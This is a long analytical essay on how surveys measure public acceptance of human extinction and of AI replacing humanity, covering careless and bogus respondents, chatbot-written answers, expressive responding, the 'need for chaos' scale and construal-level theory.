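The Americans in the 2024 study by Coleman and colleagues also ranked eight social issues by how important it was for society to prioritise them. Reducing the risk of extinction in the next 100 years came sixth, with an average rank of 5.32. Healthcare came first (2.63), followed by poverty (2.84), education (3.45), homelessness (4.18) and law and order (5.05). Transportation (5.86) and car crashes (6.67) ranked below extinction.

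Participants were split over extinction, which the average rank doesn't show. The standard deviation of its ranks, a measure of how widely they varied, was 2.73, the largest of the eight items. It would have been about 2.3 if participants had placed extinction on the list at random. The higher figure means that people tended to put extinction near the top or bottom of the list, rather than agreeing that it was sixth in importance.

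Even people who rank preventing extinction last don't necessarily accept extinction. They may think it is too unlikely to worry about, or that people who are homeless now need help more urgently. Few people seem to think nothing can be done, since 92% of the 2022 American sample said humanity could at least slightly reduce the risk.

The result also depends on showing people a list. In 2022, 62.7% of that sample agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The Americans whom Schubert and colleagues surveyed also tended to say that funding this work was more important than funding education, health care or social security. People readily call preventing extinction the top priority when no competing problem is listed, but many put homelessness first when it is on the same page.

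Coleman and colleagues tried twice to change these priorities. In January 2023 they asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's top priority. Half first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. Answering about the city first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't significantly change how people weighed extinction against other issues. In March 2023 the team gave some participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be, but the lesson didn't change their priorities either.

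The researchers suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed. But the control groups in these two experiments, which had neither the question about the city nor the lesson, gave very different answers. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction), the January group averaged +0.54 and the March group −0.68. Both groups were Americans from Prolific, surveyed two months apart. The January participants had just read about a risk that would kill the entire population of the world, and their question also referred to everyone being killed, whereas the March question used only the phrase "human extinction". The researchers did not set out to compare these groups, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. If it was the wording, the wording had more effect than the lesson in expected value.

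### "AI destroys humanity"

The closest thing to a measurement for AI comes from Germany. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the public using 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, including that AI "destroys humanity". Each person rated 15 of the statements for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. For overall value, participants had to assume that the development came true and say whether they would consider it negative or positive. The team converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

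A follow-up, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared these ratings with those of 119 academic AI experts. The table shows the average overall value for five of the statements.

| Within ten years, AI ... | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −43 | −81 |
| supervises our private life | −51 | −67 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −46 | −51 |
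| divides society | −40 | −78 |
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | −15 | +25 |

The public rated 11 of the 71 statements more negatively than the one about AI destroying humanity. These included statements about surveillance and about AI deciding on hiring and promotions. The experts rated the destruction of humanity more negatively than surveillance, and much more negatively than the public did. Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity, but their figures show the reverse.

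The German public rated the statement about AI killing them seven points more favorably than the one about AI watching them. There are good reasons not to conclude that they would prefer to be killed. One is that a gap this small could easily be due to chance, since about 230 people rated each statement and their ratings varied widely.

The other ratings of the same statement are also hard to believe. On average, the public rated AI destroying humanity as less useless than AI creating valuable works of art for sale (−29 versus −38). They also rated it as a smaller personal risk than AI writing the news (42 versus 50). Since the destruction of humanity would include the respondents, this suggests that some of them did not picture it when they answered.

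People may have given milder ratings because they thought the event unlikely, even though the question about overall value told them to assume it had happened. This could explain the ratings of personal risk, but it explains the ratings of overall value poorly, because the experts thought the destruction of humanity far less likely than the public did and still rated it worse. Across all 71 statements, the public's ratings of likelihood and value were almost unrelated.

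Haste seems a better explanation. Each participant gave 75 ratings, including those for a question about harm to society that the team later left out, and also answered a set of personality questions. Half finished in under ten minutes, which allows less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues say their method captures quick, heuristic judgments, not careful ones.

The average also doesn't show how many people accepted the destruction of humanity. There were six possible answers, from −100 to +100 in steps of 40. With an average of −43, the share of people who gave a positive answer could be anything from zero to 47%. For the experts, it could be anything from zero to 16%, and only about 25 of them rated the statement. The experts and the public also read different words, because one survey was in English and the other in German.

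The German public's average rating of −43 for the statement that AI would destroy humanity means that at least 28% of the people who rated it chose something other than the most negative answer. These people may have been reacting to the phrase and not to the event, as Yudkowsky suspects. They may also have been indifferent, or wanted to reach the end of the questionnaire.

On average, the experts welcomed AI that surpasses humans in ability, disliked AI that humans can no longer control, and strongly disliked AI that destroys humanity. The public rated loss of control and the destruction of humanity almost equally. The experts' ratings matter for AI succession because they suggest that someone who is glad to see machines surpass us may still be firmly against their getting rid of us, so it would be unfair to infer one attitude from the other.

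### Would replacement by AI be acceptable?

None of these researchers asked whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) did not include this question either, though its American surveys covered many related subjects. In mid-2023, 48% of participants agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 52% were very or somewhat concerned that it would end the human race. The rest were not necessarily content with that outcome, since some may have thought it unlikely and others said they were not sure.

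The surveys by Anthis and colleagues suggest that few Americans are eager for AI to take over. Among respondents, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and only 2.5% thought AI development was too slow. 71% agreed that sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, would deserve respect, and 38% would give it legal rights, but most also supported a ban on creating it. Many people evidently think we should treat such machines well if they exist, but that it would be better not to build them. Concern for machine minds is one starting point of the argument for succession, but by itself it is not evidence that a person accepts the conclusion.

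We can't estimate the missing number from the surveys about extinction in general, because it could be higher or lower than theirs. Many people thought extinction would be bad because it would end human progress, and some of them might mind less if machines carried on with science and music. But someone who doesn't mind the idea of humanity fading away might be furious at the idea of a company's product killing everyone. The word "humanity" is also ambiguous, because some philosophers use it to include any intelligent descendants we may have, even artificial ones. Someone who uses it that way could sincerely say that extinction would be terrible and also look forward to a world with no biological humans.

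People arguing online sometimes claim that 5% to 10% of those developing AI think it would be acceptable for AI to replace us. They cite no survey, sample or question, so the figure is hearsay. It could have started as someone's honest impression from conversations with colleagues, but such an impression depends on whom that person happened to meet and which remarks they remembered. It is also unclear whether the colleagues meant that replacement would be good, not bad, permissible or a risk worth taking.

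The figure is also easy to confuse with others of about the same size. The median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues was also 5% or 10%, but respondents were estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Between 6% and 10% of participants in each sample surveyed by Coleman and colleagues said extinction would be good, but they were members of the public and the question wasn't about AI. The German survey is too small to confirm the rumour, because only about 25 experts rated the relevant statement. Measuring a share of this size to within two and a half percentage points would require a random sample of more than 400 AI researchers.

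## Removing careless, unstable and expressive answers

In 2022, only 12 Americans, 6.5% of those surveyed, told Coleman and colleagues that human extinction would be good. If half of them had clicked without reading, the real share would be about 3%, but the published figure would still be 6.5%.

### Why small percentages are the least reliable

If 10% of the people in a survey pick one of three answers at random, they add about 3.3% of the sample to each answer. The share for an answer that 70% of attentive people choose falls slightly, to 66%. But if no attentive person chooses an answer, its share rises to 3.3%, and everyone who seems to hold that view picked it at random.

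This can be written as a formula:

observed share = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cr*

Here *c* is the share of respondents who are careless, *r* is the rate at which careless respondents pick the answer, and *p* is the true share among everyone else. Solving for *p* gives (observed share − *cr*) / (1 − *c*). Suppose 6.5% of respondents call extinction good, and 10% are careless and pick at random from three options. The true share is then about 3.5%, and about half of the "good" answers come from careless respondents, compared with one in twenty of the "bad" answers. If 19.5% of respondents were careless, they would account for all the "good" answers.

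The result depends heavily on *r*, since careless people don't always pick at random. The table shows the true share for three values of *r*. A dash marks a combination that can't have occurred, because careless people alone would have produced more than 6.5%.

| Careless share | They rarely pick "good" (*r* = 10%) | They pick at random (*r* = 33%) | They usually pick "good" (*r* = 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
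| 4% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| 7% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 6.1% | 3.5% | – |
| 15% | 5.9% | 1.8% | – |

### Bogus answers and jokes

Some careless people do favour positive answers, as the last column supposes. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, examined more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. They counted a respondent as bogus for taking the survey more than once, saying they lived outside the United States, giving several irrelevant answers to open-ended questions, or approving of everything. Bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of the opt-in samples, in which people had signed themselves up, and 1% of the two panels recruited by post from random home addresses.

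Of the bogus respondents, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Barack Obama's health care law. Some wrote "Great product" whatever the question was. When a question asked what leaders in Washington should get done, dozens pasted passages from biographies of George Washington. Such respondents might well call extinction "good" because it is the most agreeable answer available. But they are unlikely to do so 80% of the time, since the extinction question, unlike the approval questions, let them choose "neither good nor bad".

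Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes how Pew Research Center put the same question to a panel recruited by post and got 3%. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

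Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, retested a finding that 4% of Americans had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to avoid infection. They got 4% again, but they had added checks to the survey. In their first sample, 5.8% of people said they had suffered a fatal heart attack, and 11.9% said they knew the meaning of "wuttlet", which is not a word. In the second sample, 12 people passed the early checks and still reported swallowing some cleaning product. Only one of them confirmed, when asked, that they had meant to give that answer and had swallowed the product on purpose. This person reported being 20 years old, having four children and weighing 1,900 pounds, and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih".

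The paper's claim that problematic respondents made all the reports is partly true by definition, because in the second sample anyone who failed to confirm the answer counted as problematic. In the first sample, which didn't ask respondents to confirm their answers, 1.3% of those who passed the checks still reported swallowing a cleaning product. Several of the researchers also work for CloudResearch, which sells tools for screening respondents. But the open-ended answers don't depend on how "problematic" is defined, and none of them contained a believable account of drinking bleach to prevent infection.

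Other people understand the question and lie for fun. Litman and colleagues describe a study of American adolescents in which 253 said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year. Interviewers could confirm only two of these claims in person. People who make such claims often give extreme answers to other questions too, which can make unrelated things appear correlated.

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%* gave the problem its popular name. In a telephone poll, 4% of Americans had said they believed that shape-shifting reptilian people controlled the world. Alexander suspected that most of them were confused, going along with the question, annoyed at the call or joking. He wanted pollsters to also ask about a claim too absurd for anyone to believe, such as that Obama is a hippopotamus, and subtract the share who said yes.

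The 4% figure varies with how people were recruited and what answers they could choose, so subtracting it from 6.5% to get 2.5% is unreliable. It is better to ask an absurd question in the same survey with the same three options, for example whether it would be good if every child in the world had permanent toothache. Somebody who sincerely favours human extinction has no reason to call that good. However, people may joke more often when answering such a question because they find it funnier than the real one.

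### What attention checks remove

Coleman and colleagues had already dropped 13 of the 198 people they recruited for the 2022 American sample for failing an attention check. We don't know how many careless people passed it. If the check caught half of the careless people, another 13 remained, or 7% of the final sample, and the true share who thought extinction would be good was about 4.5%.

The check could have missed more careless people than that. Kennedy and colleagues included a question that told people to choose "Silver" if they were paying attention, and 84% of the bogus respondents chose it. If Coleman and colleagues' check had missed the same share, about 68 careless people would have remained. Had they picked at random, their answers alone would have put "good" at about 12% of all answers, nearly twice what the researchers found. So either the check worked better than Kennedy and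 colleagues' or the careless people chose "good" less often than chance.

To produce all 12 "good" answers, 36 of the 185 Americans would have had to answer at random, which seems like a lot for Prolific, a site with a better reputation than most. In the Chinese sample, 39 of 143 would have been enough, which is easier to believe because 59 recruits had already failed the attention check. The 9.1% from China is therefore the weakest of the three figures. For the American sample of March 2024, Coleman and colleagues mention dropping only people who didn't finish, and 6.8% still answered "good", so their attention check probably made little difference on Prolific.

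### Answers written by AI

Since late 2022, respondents have also been able to have a chatbot answer for them. Westwood (2025, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*) built a program that takes surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, and he argued that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a survey site for months. They also distinguish between programs that take surveys on their own and people who ask a chatbot for help with their answers. One author works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

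Estimates of how often survey participants use AI to write their answers vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025, recording keystrokes and pasted text. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific of using AI for a written answer, compared with more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. When they asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use.

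*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports tests on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It estimates that programs working without a human made up 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of chatbots. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's complaint that outsiders can't check the detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its tests, depending on the platform. Prolific had the lowest rate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. But 2.4% of people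 tested in person failed too. If the tests caught every program and wrongly flagged people online at that same rate, about 3.7% of Prolific's respondents were programs, several times the estimate in the study that Prolific funded.

Chatbots answering the survey can't explain the 6.5%, because Coleman and colleagues collected those answers in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In newer surveys, chatbots would probably make extinction look less popular, because a chatbot asked whether human extinction would be good will almost always say it would be bad, unless somebody has told it otherwise. If 6% of the respondents were chatbots and all of them said "bad", an observed 6.5% would mean a true share of 6.9%.

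### People with no opinion to report

Attentive and honest people can give unreliable answers too. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews. Their answers had drifted no further from the original after four years than after two, so gradual changes of mind didn't explain the switching. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and that the rest answered as if they were tossing a coin. He called such random answers non-attitudes.

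Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern even if people had stable opinions. Someone who thinks the government should build houses but not power stations has to average the two views when one question covers both, and may do it differently each time.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued instead that most people hold considerations on both sides of an issue and answer according to whichever ones come to mind. They asked people to say aloud what they were thinking about, and found that those who mentioned considerations on both sides were more likely to change their answers in a later interview. On this account, Marta might have thought of the massacre on the news when she ticked "agree". A fortnight later she might think of her sons' football match and tick "disagree". Both answers would be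 based on things she believes but has never weighed against each other.

To see what a retest could show, imagine that 1,000 people answer the same question about extinction twice, a month apart. At first, 70 of them (7%) accept it, and 35 of those accept it again. Suppose that some people always accept extinction and that everyone else accepts it at random, at one fixed rate each time. Let *a* be the share who accept it the first time and *b* the share who accept it both times. The share of stable accepters is then

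(*b* − *a*²) / (1 − 2*a* + *b*) = (0.035 − 0.0049) / (1 − 0.14 + 0.035) ≈ 3.4%

So about 34 people would be stable accepters. The other 36 would have accepted extinction by chance, at a rate of 3.8%, so only one or two of them would accept it again. If there were no stable accepters, only about 5 of the original 70 would repeat their answer.

The assumption of one fixed rate matters a great deal, though. Suppose 140 of the 1,000 are torn and accept extinction half the time, while the other 860 never do. Again, 70 people would accept it at first and 35 of them would repeat their answer, but none would be stable accepters. A third interview would help distinguish the two cases, because about 34 people would accept extinction all three times under the first assumption, compared with about 17 under the second. Converse had three interviews, but Coleman and colleagues had only one, so the stable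 share could be anything from none to all of their 6.5%.

### Expressive answers

Expressive answers are hard to detect because we usually don't know what people believe. The political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks found a question where people's beliefs were obvious. As they describe in Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said*, they showed 1,388 American adults photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration, which had just taken place, and at Obama's in 2009. They asked half which photograph came from which inauguration, and asked the others, "Which photo has more people?"

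The photograph of Obama's inauguration clearly showed a much larger crowd than the photograph of Trump's, but 15% of Trump voters said Trump's showed more people, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters. If the non-voters' 3% is the rate of ordinary mistakes, about 12% of Trump voters gave an answer they could see was false. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) reports on a replication in which Republicans again picked the wrong photograph more often than Democrats.

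Researchers disagree about how far this result applies to other questions. The photographs were in the news that week, and a Trump voter who recognised them would have understood the question's political point. When experimenters tried several ways of discouraging expressive answers about political rumours, such as the claim that Obama is a Muslim, almost as many people still endorsed them. Northwestern University's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?* describes a study that interviewed Americans eight times during and after the 2020 election and also concluded that people generally believe the falsehoods they endorse. All of these findings may be right, because a rumour is easier to believe than a claim that a photograph visibly contradicts.

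Extinction isn't a partisan issue, but people's answers about it can still express a mood. In the post on lizardmen, Alexander suggested that people who call Obama the Anti-Christ are saying "Boo Obama!" Someone who calls extinction good may likewise be saying "boo" to humanity. This is harder to detect than a lie about a photograph, because disgust with humanity is also a reason for thinking extinction good. One test is to ask whether the person would still call it good on a day when humanity had behaved well. If 5% of respondents answered expressively, they could account for most of the 6.5%, but nobody has measured how many do.

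### The need for chaos

Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed the closest measure yet of whether people want destruction. Their questionnaire on the "need for chaos", a wish to bring down the existing order, asks how far people agree with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground" and "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Another item is about fantasising that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

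In American surveys reported in 2018, 24% of respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground. About 40% said that when they thought about political and social institutions, they couldn't help thinking "just let them all burn".

The version published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2023 covers eight American studies. People with a greater need for chaos were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, even after the researchers allowed for party loyalty. People with this need also tended to want status and feel shut out of society. These links fit the theory that some people hope to gain status when the existing order falls. But the main outcome was what people said they would share, so the researchers were using one set of survey answers to predict another.

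Agreeing with any of the items raises a person's score, so someone who agrees with everything appears to love chaos. Litman and colleagues found that such people create links between unrelated answers, which could account for some of the links with sharing rumours. Careless answering can't easily account for the 24%, because if careless people agreed half the time, 48% of the sample would have to be careless to produce that figure.

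A study of political violence suggests that better questions might lower the figure substantially. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and colleagues (2022) argued that vague wording and inattentive respondents had greatly inflated estimates of how many Americans support political violence. The median of the earlier estimates was 18.5%. When they described specific acts and accounted for inattention, the median fell to 2.9%. Estimates of the need for chaos may not shrink by the same factor, but "burned to the ground" is at least as vague as "violence", and many people say it figuratively about institutions that frustrate them.

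The item about the disaster sounds closest to accepting extinction, but it describes survivors who start again, and someone who enjoys that fantasy may imagine being one of them. Arceneaux and colleagues studied the scale in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States in 2021, and found that some high scorers wanted to rebuild society while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. Only the second group resembles people who would welcome extinction, and even they may expect to survive.

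### Ways of getting an honest answer

A retest removes people who picked an answer by chance, but someone who always agrees, or makes the same joke every time, will pass it. Reversing the wording helps identify people who always agree. If Marta agrees that "it would be acceptable if AI replaced humanity" and also that "AI must never replace humanity", she wasn't reading or has no settled view. But someone who is joking and reads carefully can answer both consistently, and an honest person can misread a sentence with "never" in it.

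Asking people to explain their answers catches more careless ones. A respondent who writes that extinction would spare animals from factory farming has understood the question, while one who writes "good for productivity" was probably thinking about jobs. But people are most tempted to use a chatbot when asked for an explanation, and a chatbot can write a thoughtful defence of an answer they chose carelessly. Xu and Malkin recommend asking people not to use AI and recording how they type.

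Researchers use list experiments when they suspect that people are hiding an opinion. They give one group three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which. A second group gets the same three plus a sensitive one. If the second group's average is higher by 0.065, about 6.5% agree with the sensitive statement, and they have not had to say so directly. This would be useful if people were ashamed to say they accept extinction.

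But carelessness makes list experiments worse. Someone who picks a number at random from 0 to 3 averages 1.5, while someone who picks from 0 to 4 averages 2. If 10% of people did this, the experiment would show 5% support for a statement that nobody believed. List experiments also need much larger samples than direct questions. To measure a share of 6.5% to within two and a half percentage points, a direct question needs about 375 people. A list experiment needs nearly 25,000 if the number of statements people agree with typically varies by about one.

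Randomized response, which the economist Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, also protects people who are embarrassed by their answers. In one common version, each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal what any one person believes. If the true share of "yes" answers is 6.5%, about 53% of people should say "yes". But if 10% of people ignore the coin and say "no", only 48% say "yes", and the calculation estimates the true share at minus 4%.

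Paying people for correct answers works well for questions of fact. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) offered Americans small sums for answering political questions correctly, and for admitting when they didn't know, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank sharply. Many had evidently been answering to support their party. But to pay for correct answers about whether human extinction would be good, a researcher would first have to decide which answer was correct. If she paid for "bad", more people would say "bad", but she would learn only that they wanted the money. She could pay them to predict what other people will say, but that measures something else. She could also make people give something up to act on their answer, but that tests what they are willing to sacrifice, not whether their answer is correct.

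The psychologist Drazen Prelec devised the Bayesian truth serum (2004), a way to reward honesty without knowing the right answer. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how many others will share it. People earn points if their opinion is more common than predicted. Their score is the logarithm of the ratio between the opinion's actual share and the average prediction (a geometric average, which multiplies the predictions instead of adding them). Suppose 7% of people say extinction would be good. If the average prediction was 3%, each person who said so scores ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If it was 15%, they each score about −0.76. People earn separate points for accurate predictions.

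This works because people's own opinions are evidence of what others think. If Marta really believes extinction would be good, she should expect the view to be more common than most people predict, and so expect to score best by saying so. Prelec proved that telling the truth is the best strategy if everyone else is also truthful, the sample is large and people start from the same assumptions about the population. Respondents can hardly check this, so they mostly have to trust the researcher. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, with the rewards going to charity. Those who had the incentive admitted to more questionable research practices than those without it.

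The truth serum could discourage jokes and posturing about extinction, at least among people who want the points. But it rewards people for reporting their current opinion, even if they formed it seconds earlier while thinking about extinction in the abstract.

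## How psychological distance could produce acceptance

Even a survey with no careless answers, jokes or chatbot responses might find some people who say human extinction would be acceptable. Some of them may say so because extinction feels remote. Construal-level theory explains how remoteness could change a person's judgment, but the change need not be towards acceptance.

### From a distant event to an abstract thought

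In January, Piotr asks his neighbour Marta to help him move house in November. She says yes because friends help each other. By November she is thinking about his piano, the four flights of stairs and her bad back, and wishes she had said no.

Marta already knew about the piano and the stairs in January, but by November her construal of the favour, the way she represented it in her mind, had changed. Trope and Liberman (2003), in *Temporal Construal*, proposed that people represent the same information more abstractly when it concerns the distant future. In January Marta had a high-level construal of the favour, "helping a friend", and in November she had a low-level one, "carrying a piano downstairs". A high-level construal keeps the features that give an event its meaning. Piotr's move is one of these features because there would be no favour without it, whereas if he owned a heavy wardrobe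 instead of a piano, it would be much the same favour.

Time is one of the four kinds of distance in Trope and Liberman's *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010). The favour would be distant in space if Piotr's flat were in another country, and socially distant if a stranger were doing the carrying. It would be distant in likelihood if his move depended on winning the lottery. Each of these should make Marta think more abstractly. According to *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory*, thinking abstractly about an event can also make it feel further off. The effects of different kinds of distance don't always add up, however. According to *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, social distance and distance in time don't necessarily compound.

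Trope and Liberman trace the habit of thinking about distant events in outline to ordinary experience. People usually learn the details of an event only as it gets closer, and they can often put off deciding until then. The habit persists even when they already have the details and can't change their decision later. The theory depends on the claim that distance makes people think more abstractly, which *A Registered Report of Four Tests of Construal Level Theory* has since retested on a larger scale.

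People who think about an action in outline give more weight to its desirability, which is how much they value the result, and less to its feasibility, which is how easy it is to carry out. In experiments that Liberman and Trope published in 1998, students choosing coursework for a later date cared more about how interesting it was, while those choosing for the near future cared more about how difficult it was. In January, Marta likewise thought about how pleased Piotr would be, but in November she thought about her back. People thinking in outline also give more weight to principles, such as "friends help each other", and less to details, such as the fact that Piotr can afford removal men.

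A simple version of the theory fits in one line. Let *H* be the value someone gives an event under its abstract description, *L* the value they give its details, and *w* the weight of the abstract description, which is between 0 and 1 and rises with distance. The event's overall value to them is then

*V* = *wH* + (1 − *w*)*L*

If Marta values helping a friend at +8 and carrying the piano at −4, and *w* is 0.8 in January, the favour is worth 5.6 to her. If *w* falls to 0.3 in November, it is worth −0.4. But distance makes an event more attractive only if *H* is greater than *L*. Trope and Liberman give the opposite example of a student who looks at a neighbour's exam paper. "Cheating" sounds worse than "peeking at my neighbour's answers", so the act should seem worse from a distance.

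This is different from discounting, in which people care less about an outcome the later it comes. Discounting could make extinction in 2300 seem hardly bad at all, but not good, because it only shrinks the loss. Thinking about extinction abstractly could make it seem good, if the abstract description appealed to the person.

### Near mode and far mode

Robin Hanson took the idea of near and far mode from this research. His *Near-Far Summary* groups "here, now and us" with concrete detail and feasible acts, and "there, then and them" with abstraction, desirable goals, confident predictions and strong opinions. Trope and Liberman describe a difference of degree, but Hanson treats these as two modes of thinking, in which any one feature of a mode tends to bring the others to mind. In Hanson's terms, Marta was in far mode in January and near mode in November.

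*Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments* (Mårtensson, 2017) describes an idealistic self, which acts on values and principles, and a pragmatic self, which acts on practical concerns. Two of the researchers Mårtensson reviews proposed that distance in time brings out the idealistic self.

Hanson mainly added the argument that those ideals help people make a good impression. Marta's promise in January pleased Piotr and required nothing of her for ten months.

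The two explanations lead to different expectations about how people think in private. If Marta considers a favour ten months away on her own, Trope and Liberman would expect her to still think of it in outline, but she has no one to impress. Hanson could reply that a habit formed in company can persist in private. Still, people have little opportunity to show off in an anonymous survey, so if they accept extinction there because it feels distant, abstraction is the more likely reason. A speaker at a conference may also want to impress the audience.

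### Extinction, one distance at a time

Applying the theory to AI-caused extinction takes some guesswork, because the experiments in this area mostly concern taboos, good deeds and choices about sacrificing a few people to save many.

Distance in time is the easiest part to apply, because someone who reads that AI may one day end humanity can imagine it happening in any century. If they imagine it in 2300, they may think of it as "the next stage of evolution", whereas 2031 would make them think of their mortgage and their children's exams. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports six American studies that compared saving one life today with a less certain chance of saving ten lives later. Distance in generations and in likelihood could lead people to value the one life more than the ten. This preference can be mathematically sound, since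 a one-in-twenty chance of saving ten people saves half a person on average.

Likelihood should matter for extinction too, since someone who gives it a 1% chance can treat it as a thought experiment. The theory implies that people picture extinction more concretely once they think it likely. The panic of September 2026, when many people first heard AI researchers' estimates, would fit this. But learning of a new danger would frighten people even if it didn't make them think more concretely.

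Physical distance is harder to apply, because human extinction would happen everywhere and kill the reader's neighbours too. People may still feel that it would happen somewhere else. A reader in Lisbon, for example, might picture a laboratory in California and feel that the events are confined to that place. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports a study in which people who felt physically closer to a potential victim were less willing to sacrifice that person for the greater good.

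Extinction can feel socially distant to Marta because the word "humanity" includes her two sons without mentioning them. The machines that would succeed us are even more distant from her. She is likely to think of them abstractly too, as "intelligence" or "consciousness" rather than as a particular system with an owner and known faults. This could make them seem more appealing than a detailed description would.

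A difficulty for the distance explanation is that extinction within a few decades would be very close socially, because it would kill many of the people now discussing it and their families. A forty-year-old who says in 2026 that extinction in 2050 would be acceptable is talking about her own death at sixty-four.

Defenders of the theory can answer that psychological distance depends on how remote something feels. The word "humanity" may make people picture strangers, and a low probability may make the danger seem unreal even to those it would kill. That may well be true, but we can't use a feeling of remoteness to explain why someone accepts extinction if their acceptance is our only evidence of the feeling. A researcher would have to measure the feeling separately, for instance by asking people when they imagined extinction happening and whom they pictured.

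Distance also does not easily explain why some people who build AI look forward to it replacing humans, since they think this is likely to happen within ten years. Perhaps their work makes them think about the machines every day but seldom about the deaths.

### Why abstraction can push either way

How distance affects someone's judgment depends on what extinction means to them in the abstract (*H* in the formula). Distance should lead someone who thinks of extinction as "the murder of everyone" to judge it mainly by a principle against murder, and someone who thinks of it as "the next stage of intelligence" to judge it mainly by their hope for that stage. In both cases, distance should make the details of the deaths matter less.

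If the details are what horrify people, thinking about extinction abstractly could make it seem more acceptable because they don't picture the victims. Yudkowsky's remark about people who discuss extinction calmly fits this possibility, as do some experiments on smaller numbers of deaths. In *Up Close & Personal* (2022), people found killing one person to save many less acceptable when the dilemma was written to feel close than when it was written to feel distant. In *Concrete and abstract ways to deontology*, Körner and Volk (2014) argue that when people answer spontaneously, thinking concretely helps them visualise the harm, so they react more emotionally and are less willing to cause it.

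But distance can also strengthen moral principles, and most people have few principles more general than the ban on killing innocent people. If distance strengthens that principle, Marta would condemn an AI that kills everyone in 2300 more firmly than one that does so in 2031. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, tested the general idea in four studies. In one, people read about a brother and sister who had sex, a family that ate its dead dog, and a woman who cut up an old national flag for cleaning rags. Each story included details that made the act seem less bad, such as the siblings' use of contraception. People judged the acts to be more wrong when they imagined them happening next year than when they imagined them happening tomorrow.

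Eyal and colleagues think that people judging from a distance lose sight of the excuses but keep the principle in mind. *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* recounts another of their studies, in which people asked to describe these acts at a distance tended to choose phrases like "desecrating a national symbol" over "cutting a flag into rags". People also judged wrongs more harshly from someone else's viewpoint than from their own, and admired good deeds, such as adopting a disabled child, more when they imagined them in the distant future. The studies were small, with 40 to 58 participants in each of the last three.

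In 2012, Gong and Medin published the opposite result. They tried to change how abstractly people were thinking, without changing the distance of the acts. Half of 34 American students wrote down why they should look after their health, then the reason for that reason, and so on. The others wrote down how they could do it, then how they could do that, and so on. All of them then judged the acts involving the flag, the siblings and the dog, as well as a student cheating in an exam. On a scale where 5 was the harshest rating, the students who had answered "why" gave an average of 2.5, compared with 3.7 for those who had answered "how", so abstract thinking had made people more lenient. When Gong and Medin repeated the study that compared tomorrow with next year, using 36 people, they again found the opposite of Eyal and colleagues' result.

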